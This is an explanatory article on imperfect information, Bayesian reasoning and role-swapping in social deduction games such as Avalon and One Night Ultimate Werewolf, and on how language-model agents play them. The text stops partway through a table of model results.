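# Why imperfect information and role changes make social deduction games hard for AI agents

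## The games, their rules and what each player sees

In social deduction games, players hold secret roles on opposing sides and try to identify each other through talk, votes and limited private information. Usually a small side knows who its members are, while the larger side does not, and the small side wins by staying hidden. The best-known examples are Mafia and its variant Werewolf. Avalon, One Night Ultimate Werewolf and Blood on the Clocktower are later games of this kind. Researchers have built AI players for these games for more than a decade, and many of the recent ones run on large language models, programs that learn to read and write from huge amounts of text.

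Unlike in chess, no player in a social deduction game sees the whole state of the game, and much of what a player hears about the hidden part comes from people with a reason to lie. In some of these games, the hidden facts also change during play, so a player can be wrong about its own role.

### Mafia and Werewolf

Dimitry Davidoff, a psychology student at Moscow State University, invented Mafia in 1986. *A Mind Game* (Plotkin, 2010) reproduces an email in which Davidoff explains how. He was teaching a high-school class and wanted an activity that would fill a lot of time with little preparation. He sent a couple of students into the hall to agree secretly on a topic, which the rest of the class then had to guess. While watching, he realised that the bigger secret was who had made the agreement. The game spread through dormitories and summer camps. Plotkin learned it in 1997 at a National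 Puzzlers' League convention and replaced the gangsters with werewolves.

In Plotkin's rules, one person moderates and deals each of the others a secret card. Two players are werewolves, one is the Seer, and the rest are ordinary villagers. The game alternates between night and day. At night the players close their eyes. The werewolves open theirs, recognise each other and silently agree on a victim. Then the Seer alone wakes and points at a player, and the moderator signals whether that player is a werewolf. In the morning the moderator announces the victim, who reveals their card and may not speak again. The survivors argue until a majority votes to kill someone, who also reveals their card. The humans win when both werewolves are dead. The werewolves win when there are as many of them as humans.

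The werewolves are thus an informed minority and the villagers an uninformed majority, and the villagers have little time to learn who the werewolves are. With nine people, one of them the moderator, two werewolves face six humans. The first night leaves two werewolves against five humans. If the village then kills a human by mistake, the second night leaves two against three, and a second wrong vote loses the game for the village.

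Players can say anything. A claim is a public statement about one's own role or observations, and it may be true, a lie or an honest mistake. A werewolf can claim to be the Seer and invent an observation. The real Seer can reveal their role, but the werewolves will then almost certainly kill them that night.

### Avalon

Avalon (2012) is an Arthurian-themed variant of Don Eskridge's game The Resistance. Avalon has no killing, so all players stay in until the end, and instead of voting each day on whom to kill, they vote on whom to trust. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026), a study of AI players, describes the five-player game. The good side consists of Merlin and two Loyal Servants, and the evil side consists of the Assassin and a Minion. At the start, the two evil players learn who their partner is, Merlin learns who both evil players are, and the Servants learn nothing.

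The players then attempt up to five quests, with teams of two, three, two, three and three people. A leader proposes a team, and all five players discuss it and vote openly. If a majority rejects the team, the next player becomes leader. If a majority approves, each team member secretly hands in a card that reads Success or Fail. Good players must play Success, while evil players may play either. The group sees the shuffled cards but not who played which, and a single Fail card makes the quest fail. The good side wins after three successful quests, and the evil side wins after three failed ones.

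Because only three players are good, exactly one three-person team contains no evil player. Good needs three successes and only two quests use teams of two, so at least one success must come from a team of three. To get it, good must either find the all-good team or benefit from an evil player who plays Success to look innocent. Merlin could name the all-good team immediately, but the rules discourage this. If good wins three quests, the Assassin names one player as Merlin, and evil wins if the guess is correct. A blind guess among the three good players succeeds one time in three, and the odds improve whenever Merlin seems to know too much.

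Experiments do not always follow the published rules on failed votes. According to Dized's *The Resistance*, a rules reference, evil wins if five consecutive votes fail in one round. In Ellawela's version the fifth proposal passes automatically, so evil cannot win this way and good players risk less by repeatedly rejecting teams. Larger games add more special roles. Percival sees Merlin and the evil Morgana without knowing which is which. Mordred is evil but invisible to Merlin. Oberon is also evil, but he and the other evil players do not know each other's identities.

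### One Night Ultimate Werewolf

One Night Ultimate Werewolf, One Night for short, compresses Werewolf into one night, one discussion and one vote. The deck always has three more cards than there are players. Each player looks at one card and lays it face down, and the three left over lie face down in the centre of the table. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Discuss Strategically*, who built AI players for the game, use five players and eight cards: two Werewolves, two Villagers, a Seer, a Robber, a Troublemaker and an Insomniac. (The five-player example in *ONUW Online Narration*, the night script that the publisher Bezier Games issued in 2023, has a third Villager instead of the Insomniac.)

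During the night the players keep their eyes closed, and an announcer wakes the roles in a fixed order:

1. The Werewolves look for each other. A Werewolf who sees nobody awake knows that the other Werewolf card lies in the centre.
2. The Seer looks at one other player's card or at two of the centre cards.
3. The Robber may exchange its card for another player's card, and then looks at the card it has taken.
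4. The Troublemaker may exchange the cards of two other players, without looking at them.
5. The Insomniac looks at its own card.

The Villagers sleep through all of this. In the publisher's script, the night ends with every player moving their own card slightly, eyes closed, so that nobody can tell from a card's position whether it was swapped.

The card a player first receives is the player's initial role, and it alone determines what the player does at night. A Robber who takes the Insomniac's card does not wake again as the Insomniac. The original Insomniac does wake, and finds the Robber's card. The card in front of a player at the vote is the player's final role, and it determines which side the player is on. If the Robber steals a Werewolf card, the Robber now wins with the Werewolves. The player who lost the card now belongs to the village but has not been told. Since the Robber and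 the Troublemaker act after the Seer, a player whose card the Seer saw may have a different one by morning.

After the discussion everyone votes at the same moment by pointing at a player. Whoever has the most votes dies, and if several players tie for the most, all of them die. If nobody has more than one vote, nobody dies; with five players this happens only when each player has exactly one. Jin and colleagues give these winning conditions, all of which refer to final roles:

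- The village wins if at least one Werewolf dies, even if other players die too.
- The village also wins if no player is a Werewolf and nobody dies.
- The Werewolves win if at least one player is a Werewolf and no Werewolf dies.

In the remaining case, no player is a Werewolf but the group kills somebody anyway, and neither side wins. Both Werewolf cards land in the centre in 3 deals out of 28, or about 11%. No role in this eight-card set exchanges a centre card, so the number of Werewolves among the players stays the same from the deal to the vote, even if the cards change hands. That number can change with the Drunk, a role in the publisher's wider cast who must take a centre card without looking at it.

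### Blood on the Clocktower

Blood on the Clocktower, designed by Steven Medway and released in 2022, gives each of its five to twenty players a character with its own ability. One evil player is the Demon, who kills at night, and the Minions help the Demon. According to the Blood on the Clocktower Wiki's *Rules Explanation*, good wins if the Demon dies, and evil wins when only two players are left alive. Each day the group may execute the player with the most votes, if that player has votes from at least half the living. Dead players can still talk, but they have only one vote for the rest of the game. A neutral Storyteller runs the nights and may give false information to a player whose character is drunk or poisoned, without telling the player. A player's character can also change during the game. The Blood on the Clocktower Wiki's *States* requires the Storyteller to tell the player privately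 when this happens, with a few exceptions such as the Drunk, who believes from the start that it is some other character.

### Information states, worlds and beliefs

All four are games of imperfect information, meaning players cannot see everything that has happened or every card in play. Game theory has precise terms for what a player does and does not know.

A player's information state is everything that player has seen and done so far. Jin and colleagues define it with a function that assigns an information state to every possible situation in the game. If two situations give a player the same information state, the player cannot tell them apart and has the same actions to choose from in both. They also assume perfect recall, meaning that each information state contains all the player's earlier information states and actions.

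A world is one complete account of the hidden facts, meaning who received which card and what everyone did at night. Before the night actions, the eight One Night cards, which include two identical pairs, can be arranged in 10,080 ways across the five players and three centre places. A player who sees that their card is a Villager can rule out all but 2,520 of these arrangements. A Werewolf who opens their eyes and sees their partner can rule out all but 360. The night actions then multiply these numbers, because each arrangement can develop in several ways.

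A belief gives a probability to each world that fits the player's information state. Bayes' rule is the recipe for changing a belief when new information arrives: take how likely each world was before, multiply by how likely the new information would be if that world were the true one, and rescale the results so that they add up to one. For a world w and an information state h,

b(w | h) = p(w) · p(h | w) / Σ p(w′) · p(h | w′),

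where p(w) is the probability of the world beforehand, p(h | w) is the probability of seeing h in that world, and the sum runs over all worlds w′.

Suppose you are the Seer in the five-player game. Seven cards are hidden from you, four in front of the other players and three in the centre. Two of them are Werewolves, and they can be in any of 21 equally likely pairs of positions. You look at two centre cards, and neither is a Werewolf.

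| Werewolves dealt to the other players | Probability before looking | Chance of seeing no Werewolf | Product | Belief after looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 6/21 | 1 | 6/21 | 60% |
| One | 12/21 | 1/3 | 4/21 | 40% |
| None | 3/21 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Before looking, your best guess was that one of the other players had received a Werewolf card. Now your best guess is that two of them did, even though you haven't looked at any of their cards.

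The middle column is easy to fill in here because it depends only on the shuffle. When the new information is another player's claim, the column has to show how likely that player would be to make the claim in each world, which can't be calculated from the deck. In One Night, the belief also has to cover the player's own final role, and Jin and colleagues define it as a belief about the roles of everyone at the table, including the player who holds it.

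### How a language-model agent takes a turn

A language-model agent is a player run by a large language model that reads the game's text and answers with speech, votes and actions. An ordinary computer program acts as the moderator, dealing the roles and tracking the true state of the game. On each player's turn, the program sends the model a text prompt containing what that player is allowed to know, then extracts the move from the model's reply. The model by itself retains nothing between calls, so the prompt has to repeat or summarise the game so far. The prompt is in effect the agent's information state, and the agent has no record of anything the program leaves out.

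In Ellawela's Avalon experiments, each agent runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 model and receives its role, any names that role is allowed to know, the record of quests and votes, and the transcript of the discussion. When speaking, it must comment in one or two sentences on whom to trust, and the prompt reminds Merlin to guide the group subtly and evil players to deceive. To vote, the agent returns a short structured reply containing "approve" or "reject" and a reason. An evil agent on a quest chooses success or failure in the same format, while the program plays Success for good agents, who have no choice. The average decision took between 7.5 and 107 seconds, depending on how much reasoning the experimenter allowed. In some experiments, the prompt also contained the agent's notes on earlier games with the same opponents.

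At night, Jin and colleagues' One Night agents act directly on what they have observed. During the day, the model first writes down its beliefs about everyone's roles. A separate component then picks a discussion tactic, such as giving honest evidence or making a deceptive accusation, and the model writes a speech to match. Before voting, the model writes down its beliefs again. These beliefs are text that the model produces when prompted, and the procedure doesn't force them to follow Bayes' rule.

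Who speaks, and when, also varies. Ellawela's agents speak once per proposal in a fixed order that starts with the leader, while Jin and colleagues run three rounds of discussion. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes Werewolf Arena, a tournament for Werewolf agents in which players bid for the next turn to speak. The survey also separates three skills that a single win rate combines: producing a credible statement, choosing a useful action and inferring what others conceal. An agent may be good at one and poor at another. The rules determine how much each skill matters, and this differs considerably across the four games.

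### The four games compared

| Game | Do roles stay fixed? | Do night actions interact? | Do the rules themselves produce false information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf (Plotkin's rules) | Yes | Only through death: the werewolves can kill the Seer before the Seer reports | No, the moderator always answers the Seer truthfully |
| Avalon (five players) | Yes | No, players only learn names at the start | No, false statements come only from players |
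| One Night (eight cards) | No, the Robber and the Troublemaker move cards | Yes, later swaps can undo what earlier roles saw | No, every look is accurate at the time, but it can go out of date |
| Blood on the Clocktower | Mostly, though some abilities change a player's character or side | Yes, one player's ability can disable another's | Yes, the Storyteller may misinform drunk or poisoned players |

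## What can be worked out when hidden roles stay fixed

In Avalon and in plain Werewolf, nobody's role changes after the deal. Players only have to find out who received which card, and whatever they learn about a player's role stays true for the rest of the game.

### Counting from a Servant's seat

Suppose you are Eve, a Loyal Servant in five-player Avalon, and the others are Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave. Two of them are evil, so there are six possible pairs: Alice and Bob, Alice and Carol, Alice and Dave, Bob and Carol, Bob and Dave, or Carol and Dave. At the start, each pair has a probability of one in six, so each of the four players has a one in two chance of being evil.

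Alice and Bob go on the first quest, and one Fail card turns up. At least one of them must be evil, so Carol and Dave can't be the evil pair, and five possible pairs remain. If you also knew that evil players always play Fail, you could rule out Alice and Bob as the pair, because they would have played two Fail cards, and four pairs would remain.

A successful quest would not have ruled anything out, because an evil player may play Success on purpose. It could still have changed the probabilities, by an amount that depends on how often evil players do this. The table shows the probabilities given by Bayes' rule for four habits the evil side might have on two-person quests. Bob's figures are the same as Alice's, and Dave's are the same as Carol's.

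| Habit of the evil side | One Fail card: Alice evil | One Fail card: Carol evil | Success: Alice evil | Success: Carol evil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every evil player on the quest plays Fail | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Each evil player plays Fail 7 times in 10 | 57% | 43% | 30% | 70% |
| If any evil players are on the quest, exactly one plays Fail | 60% | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| Evil players always play Success | cannot happen | cannot happen | 50% | 50% |

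In the first row, the Fail card leaves each player as suspicious as before, but you now know that one of Alice and Bob is evil and so is one of Carol and Dave. A team of you, Alice and Bob is therefore certain to contain an evil player. An agent that kept only one suspicion score per player would miss this, so an agent needs to track how likely each pair of players is to be the evil pair.

What you learn also depends on who went on the quest. If you had gone with Alice and the quest had failed, you would know that she was evil, and only three pairs would remain. If Alice, Bob and Carol went without you and one Fail card appeared, you couldn't rule out any pair for certain, because every possible pair includes at least one of those three.

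Now suppose Carol and Dave go on the third quest, which also needs two people, and it fails too. There is one evil player in each pair, so everyone can work out that Eve is good. Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues gave this puzzle to language models in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025), and told them that each evil player fails a quest 70% of the time. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did not work out that Eve must be good. The wrong answer printed in the paper gives every player a 50% chance of being evil, on the grounds that each player appears in half of the possible pairs. Larger models solved the puzzle but made mistakes as games grew longer, and Rahimirad and colleagues moved the counting into separate software.

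Human players also misread quest results. *Bayesianism and use of Evidence in Social Deduction Games*, a LessWrong post, describes a quest that succeeds with two people, then fails when a third joins them. Some players conclude that the third person did it. More experienced players ignore the first quest and suspect all three equally. The post recommends asking how likely a spy is to lie low by letting the first quest succeed. Suppose Alice and Bob succeed, then Carol joins them and one Fail card appears, while you sit out both quests. If spies never lie low, Carol is certainly a spy. If they lie low 3 times in 10 on the first quest and always spoil the second with a single Fail card, the probability that she is a spy is 70%. If they always lie low on the first quest, it is still 50%.

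Evil players can do better by letting some quests succeed. In *Solving Resistance*, Panchekha analysed the five-player game without Merlin and at first assumed that evil players always sabotage, so his program gave the good side an 80% chance of winning. After readers pointed out the error, he corrected the figure to about 30%. The evil side can let both two-person quests succeed, which reveals nothing about who is evil, and sabotage every three-person quest it can. Good then needs one success in the other three quests. Only one of the ten possible three-person teams is all good, so trying three different teams gives a 30% chance of finding it.

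You could do better than that if the others trusted you. You know you are good, so you can narrow the all-good team to six possible three-person teams, and three attempts would find the right one half the time. But the group can't rely on your knowledge, because an evil player would also claim to be a Servant.

### How this differs from poker

Computer programs have beaten top professionals at poker, which is also a game of imperfect information. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) explains why those methods don't transfer directly to Avalon. The two players in heads-up poker know they are opponents and never need to cooperate, whereas a Servant in Avalon needs teammates and doesn't know who they are. Both games involve bluffing, but a Servant who hears an accusation doesn't know whether it comes from an opponent, and so has to judge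 the accuser and the accused together.

Hidden information also builds up differently in Avalon than in poker. In poker the cards are secret, but everyone sees every action after the deal. In Avalon players choose quest cards in secret, and the others have to infer them from the result. If Alice and Bob fail a quest, at least one of them is evil, but the result doesn't show which. Serrino and colleagues count 60 ways to assign the roles at a five-player table. A Servant who knows only their own card can reduce these to 24, four for each of the six possible evil pairs.

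They also calculate that five-player Avalon has at least 10^56 information states. Heads-up limit poker has about 10^14. Poker programs shrink their problem by treating similar bets alike, such as 104 and 105 chips, but approving a team and rejecting it are too different to group this way.

Game theorists call free conversation "cheap talk" because it has no direct effect on payoffs and commits the speaker to nothing. Serrino and colleagues' agent played without it. For a language-model agent, conversation is a large part of the game, and some of the speakers want to mislead it.

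Two-player poker also has a clearer standard of good play. Because one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent. With five players on two secret teams, there can be many equilibria, and a player's result depends on whether their teammates play the same one. So it isn't obvious what a program should compute.

### Hidden-role games as a formal object

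Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden-Role Games*, gave the first general definition of such games and of what it means to solve one. A hidden-role game starts by randomly assigning each player to one of two teams. Every player learns at least their own team, and members of the informed team learn everyone's. Some players may know more, as Merlin does, and players can receive further private information later. The two teams' payoffs always sum to zero. Teams stay fixed for the whole game, so the definition excludes One Night, where a Robber can change sides during the night.

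To analyse the game, Carminati and colleagues split every player into two imaginary ones. One of them acts if the player turns out to be good, and the other acts if the player turns out to be evil. Both speak under the same name, so the rest of the table can't tell which one is acting. Five-player Avalon becomes a game of ten players whose teams are public. The value of the game to the good side is then

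V = max over x of min over y of u(x, y),

where x is a plan for all the good halves and y is a plan for all the evil halves. The good side chooses its plan first, including how its members will communicate. The evil side knows that plan and picks the best reply to it. A good plan that achieves V is called a hidden-role equilibrium.

The good side has to commit first, even though this may seem unfair to it, because the game would not work in the reverse order. If the evil side committed first, the good players could agree on a long random password and all announce it at the start. The evil players would not know it, so everyone's team would be public.

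Nash equilibrium, the most familiar solution in game theory, only requires that no player can gain by changing strategy alone, so teams can get stuck in bad equilibria. Suppose two teammates each receive one point if both choose left, two points if both choose right and nothing otherwise. Both choosing left is a Nash equilibrium, though both choosing right is better. A stronger solution concept lets teammates agree on secret random signals before play, but it doesn't fit hidden role games because players don't have teams at that point.

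Secret signals can change these games a great deal, as an example by Carminati and colleagues shows. Three players receive three cards, two marked good and one marked evil. They talk, then vote for a winner, and the winner's team wins. If no one gets a majority, evil wins. The evil player can behave exactly like a good one, so the good side wins at most two times in three. If the good cards are instead labeled "good A" and "good B", both good players can truthfully say which card they hold. The evil player can copy at most one of these labels, so at least one good player has made a valid claim that nobody else has made. The players elect that person, and good always wins. Avalon's Servant cards also have different pictures, but by convention players don't use them this way.

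### How hard the solution is to compute

Carminati and colleagues found an efficient method for solving games in which players can send private messages and the evil players are a minority who act as if one person controlled them. The method adds an imaginary mediator whom everyone knows to be good. All players privately report what they know, and the mediator tells each one what to do. Evil players can lie to the mediator, but only with reports that a good player could have made, since any other report would expose them. This produces a two-player game between the mediator and a single adversary, which standard algorithms can solve.

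The good side then has to manage without the mediator. Secure multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic protocols, lets a group calculate a joint result while keeping each member's input secret. The players can use it to do the mediator's job as long as more than half of them follow the protocol.

The computation becomes much harder when these conditions fail. If players can speak only in public, computing the value is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method. If the evil players can't act as one, it is coNP-hard, a closely related kind of difficulty. If both conditions fail, the problem belongs to a class that researchers believe is even harder. When the only restriction is public talk, Carminati and colleagues leave open whether any method can find the value in finite time. People around a table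 face this restriction because they talk in public and don't run cryptographic protocols. Language-model agents that only take turns speaking to the whole group face it too.

The same researchers found exact solutions for several versions of Avalon with private messages, after reducing the game from about 10^56 nodes to 10^8 or fewer. In these versions, the evil players gain nothing from being able to act as one. The table gives the good side's chance of winning under perfect play. Mordred is evil, but Merlin is not told so.

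| Special roles | Five players | Six players |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| Merlin | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Merlin and Mordred | 41.0% | 52.5% |
| Merlin and two Mordreds | 27.8% | 29.1% |
| Merlin, Mordred, Percival and Morgana | 55.8% | too large to solve |

The 30% in the first row agrees with Panchekha's corrected figure. Carminati and colleagues proved that, in the five-player game with private messages, making the two-person quests succeed automatically doesn't change the value. If the teams were public, the good side would always win, so secrecy cuts its chance by a factor of 3.3. For five players with two evil ones, the worst possible factor in any game of this type is ten, because the good side can always guess one of the ten possible evil pairs and play as if the guess were correct.

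Adding Merlin raises the good side's chance of winning from 30% to 67%. With private messages and a simulated mediator, the good side always completes three quests, and the Assassin can do no better than guess which of three good players is Merlin. Ordinary play would be harder for Merlin, because he has to hide what he knows while speaking in public.

Against two Mordreds, Merlin sees no evil players, but the Merlin card is still useful because the mediator can learn who holds it and build teams around that player. Only six teams are then possible, and three attempts find the right one half the time. The Assassin's guess lowers the good side's value from 50% to 27.8%, and false claims to be Merlin don't reduce it further. Without teams built around Merlin, the good side would win 30% of the time and then survive the Assassin's guess two times in three, which gives 20%. As in the three-card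 example, a label that only one good player holds is useful even if it gives that player no knowledge.

### What one detective is worth

Mafia gives a cleaner measure of how much reliable information helps, because the detective role can be added or removed. Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008), in *Mafia*, study a game with R players, M of them mafia members. Days and nights work much as in Plotkin's Werewolf. The game may have no detective, one or several, and each detective can check one player per night, as the Seer does.

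Without detectives, the citizens' best strategy is to kill a player chosen at random. All living players announce a number at the same time, and the remainder after dividing the total by the number of living players determines who is killed. The choice is random if even one player picks their number at random, and the citizens can carry it out by vote as long as they are a majority. No other plan can do better, because mafia members can follow any plan just as citizens would until they outnumber the citizens.

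The two sides then have similar chances when the mafia's size is proportional to the square root of R. In simulations by Braverman and colleagues, the game was even at about 0.643√R mafia members, or about 6 in a game of 100 players and 64 in a game of 10,000. *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* (2008), a reply, corrected the statement of the theorem behind this result and confirmed the square root. It also proved the original paper's conjecture that if d of every r rounds are days, the mafia size that makes the game even grows like R raised to the power d/r. A mafia that acts more often can therefore be smaller and still have an even chance.

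For small games, Migdał (2010), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, derived an exact formula for the mafia's chance of winning. A lone mafia member wins more often with nine players (40.6%) than with four (37.5%), despite facing five more citizens. If the total is even, the last vote can come down to one citizen and one mafia member, so a random choice hits the mafia member half the time, whereas if the total is odd, the last vote has two citizens and one mafia member, and the chance is only one in three.

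The same arithmetic works for Plotkin's Werewolf game, with two werewolves, six humans and a night before the first vote. Without the Seer's power, the village has a 2/7 chance of killing a werewolf on the first day. Its chance of winning is then 7/15 if it succeeds and 2/15 if it misses, which gives 8/35, or about 23%, overall. Migdał admits that this leaves out everything people reveal by how they talk and vote. In his experience, strangers usually do kill more or less at random, while players who know each other well can pick up very faint signals.

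Adding one detective to a large game means the mafia needs to be a fixed fraction of all players to keep a real chance of winning, instead of only the square root of the number of players. Braverman and colleagues proved this for mafias smaller than one player in 49. They didn't calculate the exact fraction that gives both sides an equal chance.

According to Braverman and colleagues, the detective in a large game should collect the names of citizens rather than find mafia members for the group to kill. A detective who looks for mafia members will probably die after checking about half of them, and the other half is still too many for the citizens. While the others vote at random, the detective checks players in secret, then sends each confirmed citizen the full list in encrypted form and asks to be killed. The death reveals the detective's role, which proves that the list is genuine. If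 several players claim to be the detective, the group kills them all, so the mafia has no reason to make the claim. The listed citizens can then coordinate their votes in secret, much as the mafia does at night.

In a game with 10,000 players and 100 mafia members, the mafia is the favourite if there is no detective, since 64 members would already make the game even. If there is a detective, the strategy is for them to check players for 1,000 nights. The detective has at most about a 20% chance of dying too early. A detective who survives should have a list of around 700 living citizens, against at most 100 mafia members. With enough detectives, the citizens can win almost every game against a mafia that makes up any fixed fraction of the players below one half.

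These results depend on how the players can communicate and vote, as well as on what they know. The strategy without detectives needs simultaneous announcements, so that the mafia can't wait and adjust the total. The main strategy with a detective needs private messages and anonymous votes. Braverman and colleagues also give a version with only public speech, in which the detective waits until more than half of the living players are confirmed citizens and then reads out their names. If fewer than one player in 72 is in the mafia, this version succeeds with a probability of at least 1 in 108, whatever the size of the game. But its success rate does not approach certainty as the mafia's share shrinks, because even a mafia of about √R members has some chance of killing the detective before the list is ready.

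Both versions also rely on the detective's checks being correct and staying correct. A player the detective confirmed as a citizen on the first night must still be a citizen when the list comes out hundreds of rounds later.

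## Night actions in a fixed order and how true information goes out of date

In Mafia, what the detective learns about a player stays true for the whole game, but in One Night, what the Seer learns can become false before morning. Jin and colleagues give a simple case in which the Seer looks at a player's card and sees a Werewolf, and then the Robber takes that card. The Seer's report was true at the time of the observation but is now outdated, so anyone who votes based on it will vote for the wrong player.

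### Events that show cards and events that move them

Night actions happen in a fixed order. Some show a player a card, some move cards, and the Robber's action does both.

| Step | Role | What the player learns | Cards that move | Roles that can make it outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Werewolves | Who the other Werewolf is, or that its card lies in the centre | None | Robber and Troublemaker, unless the card is in the centre |
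| 2 | Seer | One player's card, or two centre cards | None | Robber and Troublemaker, unless the cards are in the centre |
| 3 | Robber | The card it has taken | Its own and another player's | Troublemaker |
| 4 | Troublemaker | Nothing about what any card is | Those of two other players | None |
| 5 | Insomniac | Its own card | None | None |

"Player 4 had a Werewolf card at step 2" stays true after later swaps, but "Player 4 is a Werewolf" can become false. An agent can update the undated claim by following the card through every later swap in order. A swap that doesn't involve the card's place leaves it there. If r(p) is the place where a card at place p ends up after the Robber's swap, and t(p) is the same for the Troublemaker's swap, then a card that the Seer saw in front of player p is in front of player t(r(p)) at dawn.

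To estimate how often the Seer's information goes out of date, we can take a case in the five-player game where the Seer sees a Werewolf card in front of Player 4. We assume that the Robber and the Troublemaker, if they are in play, always swap cards and choose their targets at random.

- If only the Robber is in play, it takes Player 4's card one time in four.
- If only the Troublemaker is in play, three of the six pairs it can choose include Player 4, so the card moves half the time.
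- If both are in play, the card has moved by dawn 7 times in 12. This is slightly less than you would get by combining the two chances, because the Troublemaker sometimes puts a stolen card back.

Among the deals that fit what you saw, 20% have both the Robber and the Troublemaker in play, 30% have only the Robber, 30% have only the Troublemaker, and 20% have neither. Overall, the card you saw has moved about 34% of the time.

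The timing of a swap matters more than the role that makes it. The publisher's wider set of roles includes the Doppelgänger, who wakes first, looks at another player's card and becomes that role. According to *ONUW Online Narration*, a Doppelgänger who copies the Robber swaps immediately. This happens before the Seer looks, so it can't make the Seer's information outdated, as the real Robber's later swap can.

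### The same two swaps in two orders

Swaps can also interfere with each other. Suppose Player 1 is the Robber, Player 2 is a Villager and Player 4 is a Werewolf. The Robber swaps cards with Player 4, and the Troublemaker swaps the cards of Players 4 and 2.

| Order | Event | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Deal | Robber | Villager | Werewolf |
| Robber first (the real order) | Robber swaps with Player 4 | Werewolf | Villager | Robber |
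| | Troublemaker swaps 4 and 2 | **Werewolf** | Robber | Villager |
| Troublemaker first | Troublemaker swaps 4 and 2 | Robber | Werewolf | Villager |
| | Robber swaps with Player 4 | Villager | **Werewolf** | Robber |

Under the real rules, Player 1 ends up as the Werewolf, since t(r(4)) = t(1) = 1. If the order were reversed, it would be Player 2, since r(t(4)) = r(2) = 2. An agent that remembers both swaps but applies them in the wrong order will accuse the wrong player.

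The order matters when the two swaps have exactly one player in common. Swaps with no player in common don't affect each other, and swaps of the same two players cancel out in either order. When both roles swap, the order changes the result in 15 of the 24 possible combinations of targets.

### The night of the "hard" deal

Jin and colleagues tested their agents on two fixed deals, labelled "easy" and "hard" after human evaluators had judged their difficulty. In the hard deal, the three centre cards are a Werewolf and two Villagers. The table shows the card in front of each player after each step.

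| After this step | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Player 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal | Robber | Insomniac | Seer | Werewolf | Troublemaker |
| Player 4 wakes as the only Werewolf | Robber | Insomniac | Seer | Werewolf | Troublemaker |
| Player 3 looks at Player 4's card | Robber | Insomniac | Seer | Werewolf | Troublemaker |
| Player 1 swaps with Player 4 | Werewolf | Insomniac | Seer | Robber | Troublemaker |
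| Player 5 swaps Players 2 and 3 | Werewolf | Seer | Insomniac | Robber | Troublemaker |
| Player 2 looks at its own card | Werewolf | Seer | Insomniac | Robber | Troublemaker |

The two swaps have no player in common, so their order doesn't matter here. What matters is that the Seer looked before the Robber acted. If each player assumes that nothing changed after their own last observation, they wake up with these beliefs:

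| Player | Belief at dawn | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I have a Werewolf card, and Player 4 has the Robber | Yes |
| 2 | I have the Seer card | Yes |
| 3 | I have the Seer card, and Player 4 has a Werewolf | No, Player 3 has the Insomniac and Player 4 has the Robber |
| 4 | I have a Werewolf card, and the other one is in the centre | Only the part about the centre |
| 5 | I have the Troublemaker card, and Players 2 and 3 have each other's cards | Yes |

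Players 3 and 4 are both wrong about their own cards, and Player 3 is also wrong about Player 4's. A careful player would allow for such errors and hold these beliefs less firmly.

Player 2 finds the Seer card, so the Troublemaker must have been in play and moved Player 2's card, because the Robber alone would have left the Robber card in its place. If Player 5 then reports swapping the cards of Players 2 and 3, Player 2 can trace the Seer card back to Player 3. What a player sees late in the night can support a claim about the start of the night, as long as the players undo the swaps in reverse order.

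The Seer's information also goes out of date in the easy deal. Player 3, the Seer, looks at Player 4's card and sees the Robber, but Player 4 then takes the Troublemaker's card from Player 1. Player 2 keeps the Werewolf card all night, so a group that ignored every swap would still look for the right player. In the hard deal, a group that ignored the swaps would look for Player 4, who is now on the village side.

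### How many worlds the night creates

There are 10,080 possible deals, and the cards can then move during the night. The Robber can leave the cards alone or swap with any of four players, which gives five options. The Troublemaker can do nothing or swap any of six pairs, which gives seven. If both are in play, the cards can move in 5 × 7 = 35 ways.

| Swapping roles in play | Deals | Ways to move cards | Worlds |
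|---|---|---|---|
| Robber and Troublemaker | 3,600 | 35 | 126,000 |
| Robber only | 2,700 | 5 | 13,500 |
| Troublemaker only | 2,700 | 7 | 18,900 |
| Neither | 1,080 | 1 | 1,080 |
| Total | 10,080 | | 159,480 |

These numbers leave out the Seer's choice of where to look, which doesn't move any cards. Some combinations also rearrange the cards in the same way, so the 35 combinations produce only 23 different rearrangements.

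A computer can easily list 159,480 worlds, and a few honest reports rule out nearly all of them. Suppose you are Player 5 in the hard deal. You were dealt the Troublemaker and swapped the cards of Players 2 and 3, which leaves 4,140 worlds. Player 3 now says, "I was the Seer, and I saw a Werewolf in front of Player 4." If you believe this, 156 worlds remain, and Player 4 still has the card that the Seer saw in 132 of them. Then Player 1 says, "I was the Robber, and I swapped with Player 4." If you believe this too, 12 worlds remain, and Player 1 has that Werewolf card in all of them.

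The second report moves suspicion from Player 4 to Player 1, but only if you place the swap after the Seer's look. If you take the Seer's report to describe the cards in the morning, you will still vote for Player 4. The second Werewolf card is in the centre in 9 of the 12 worlds and in front of Player 3 in the other 3. In a real game, Player 1 would have a good reason to keep quiet, because it is now a Werewolf.

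### How well language models follow stated swaps

Researchers have tested language models on the same kind of tracking, without the lying. The model reads where some objects start, then a list of swaps, and has to say where one or all of them end up. Models do much better when they write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought. According to *WMIP* (2026), three models from 2022 scored between 53% and 85% on a standard object-swapping test when they did this, and close to chance when they didn't.

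*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) includes a test that closely resembles One Night. One person holds an apple, another holds a banana and a third holds nothing, and pairs of them swap what they hold. As with the Troublemaker's action, the text names the people who swap but not the objects. The table shows how often three of the models gave the right answer. Guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

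| Model | One swap | Two swaps | Three swaps | Five swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62% | 45% | 25% | 31% |
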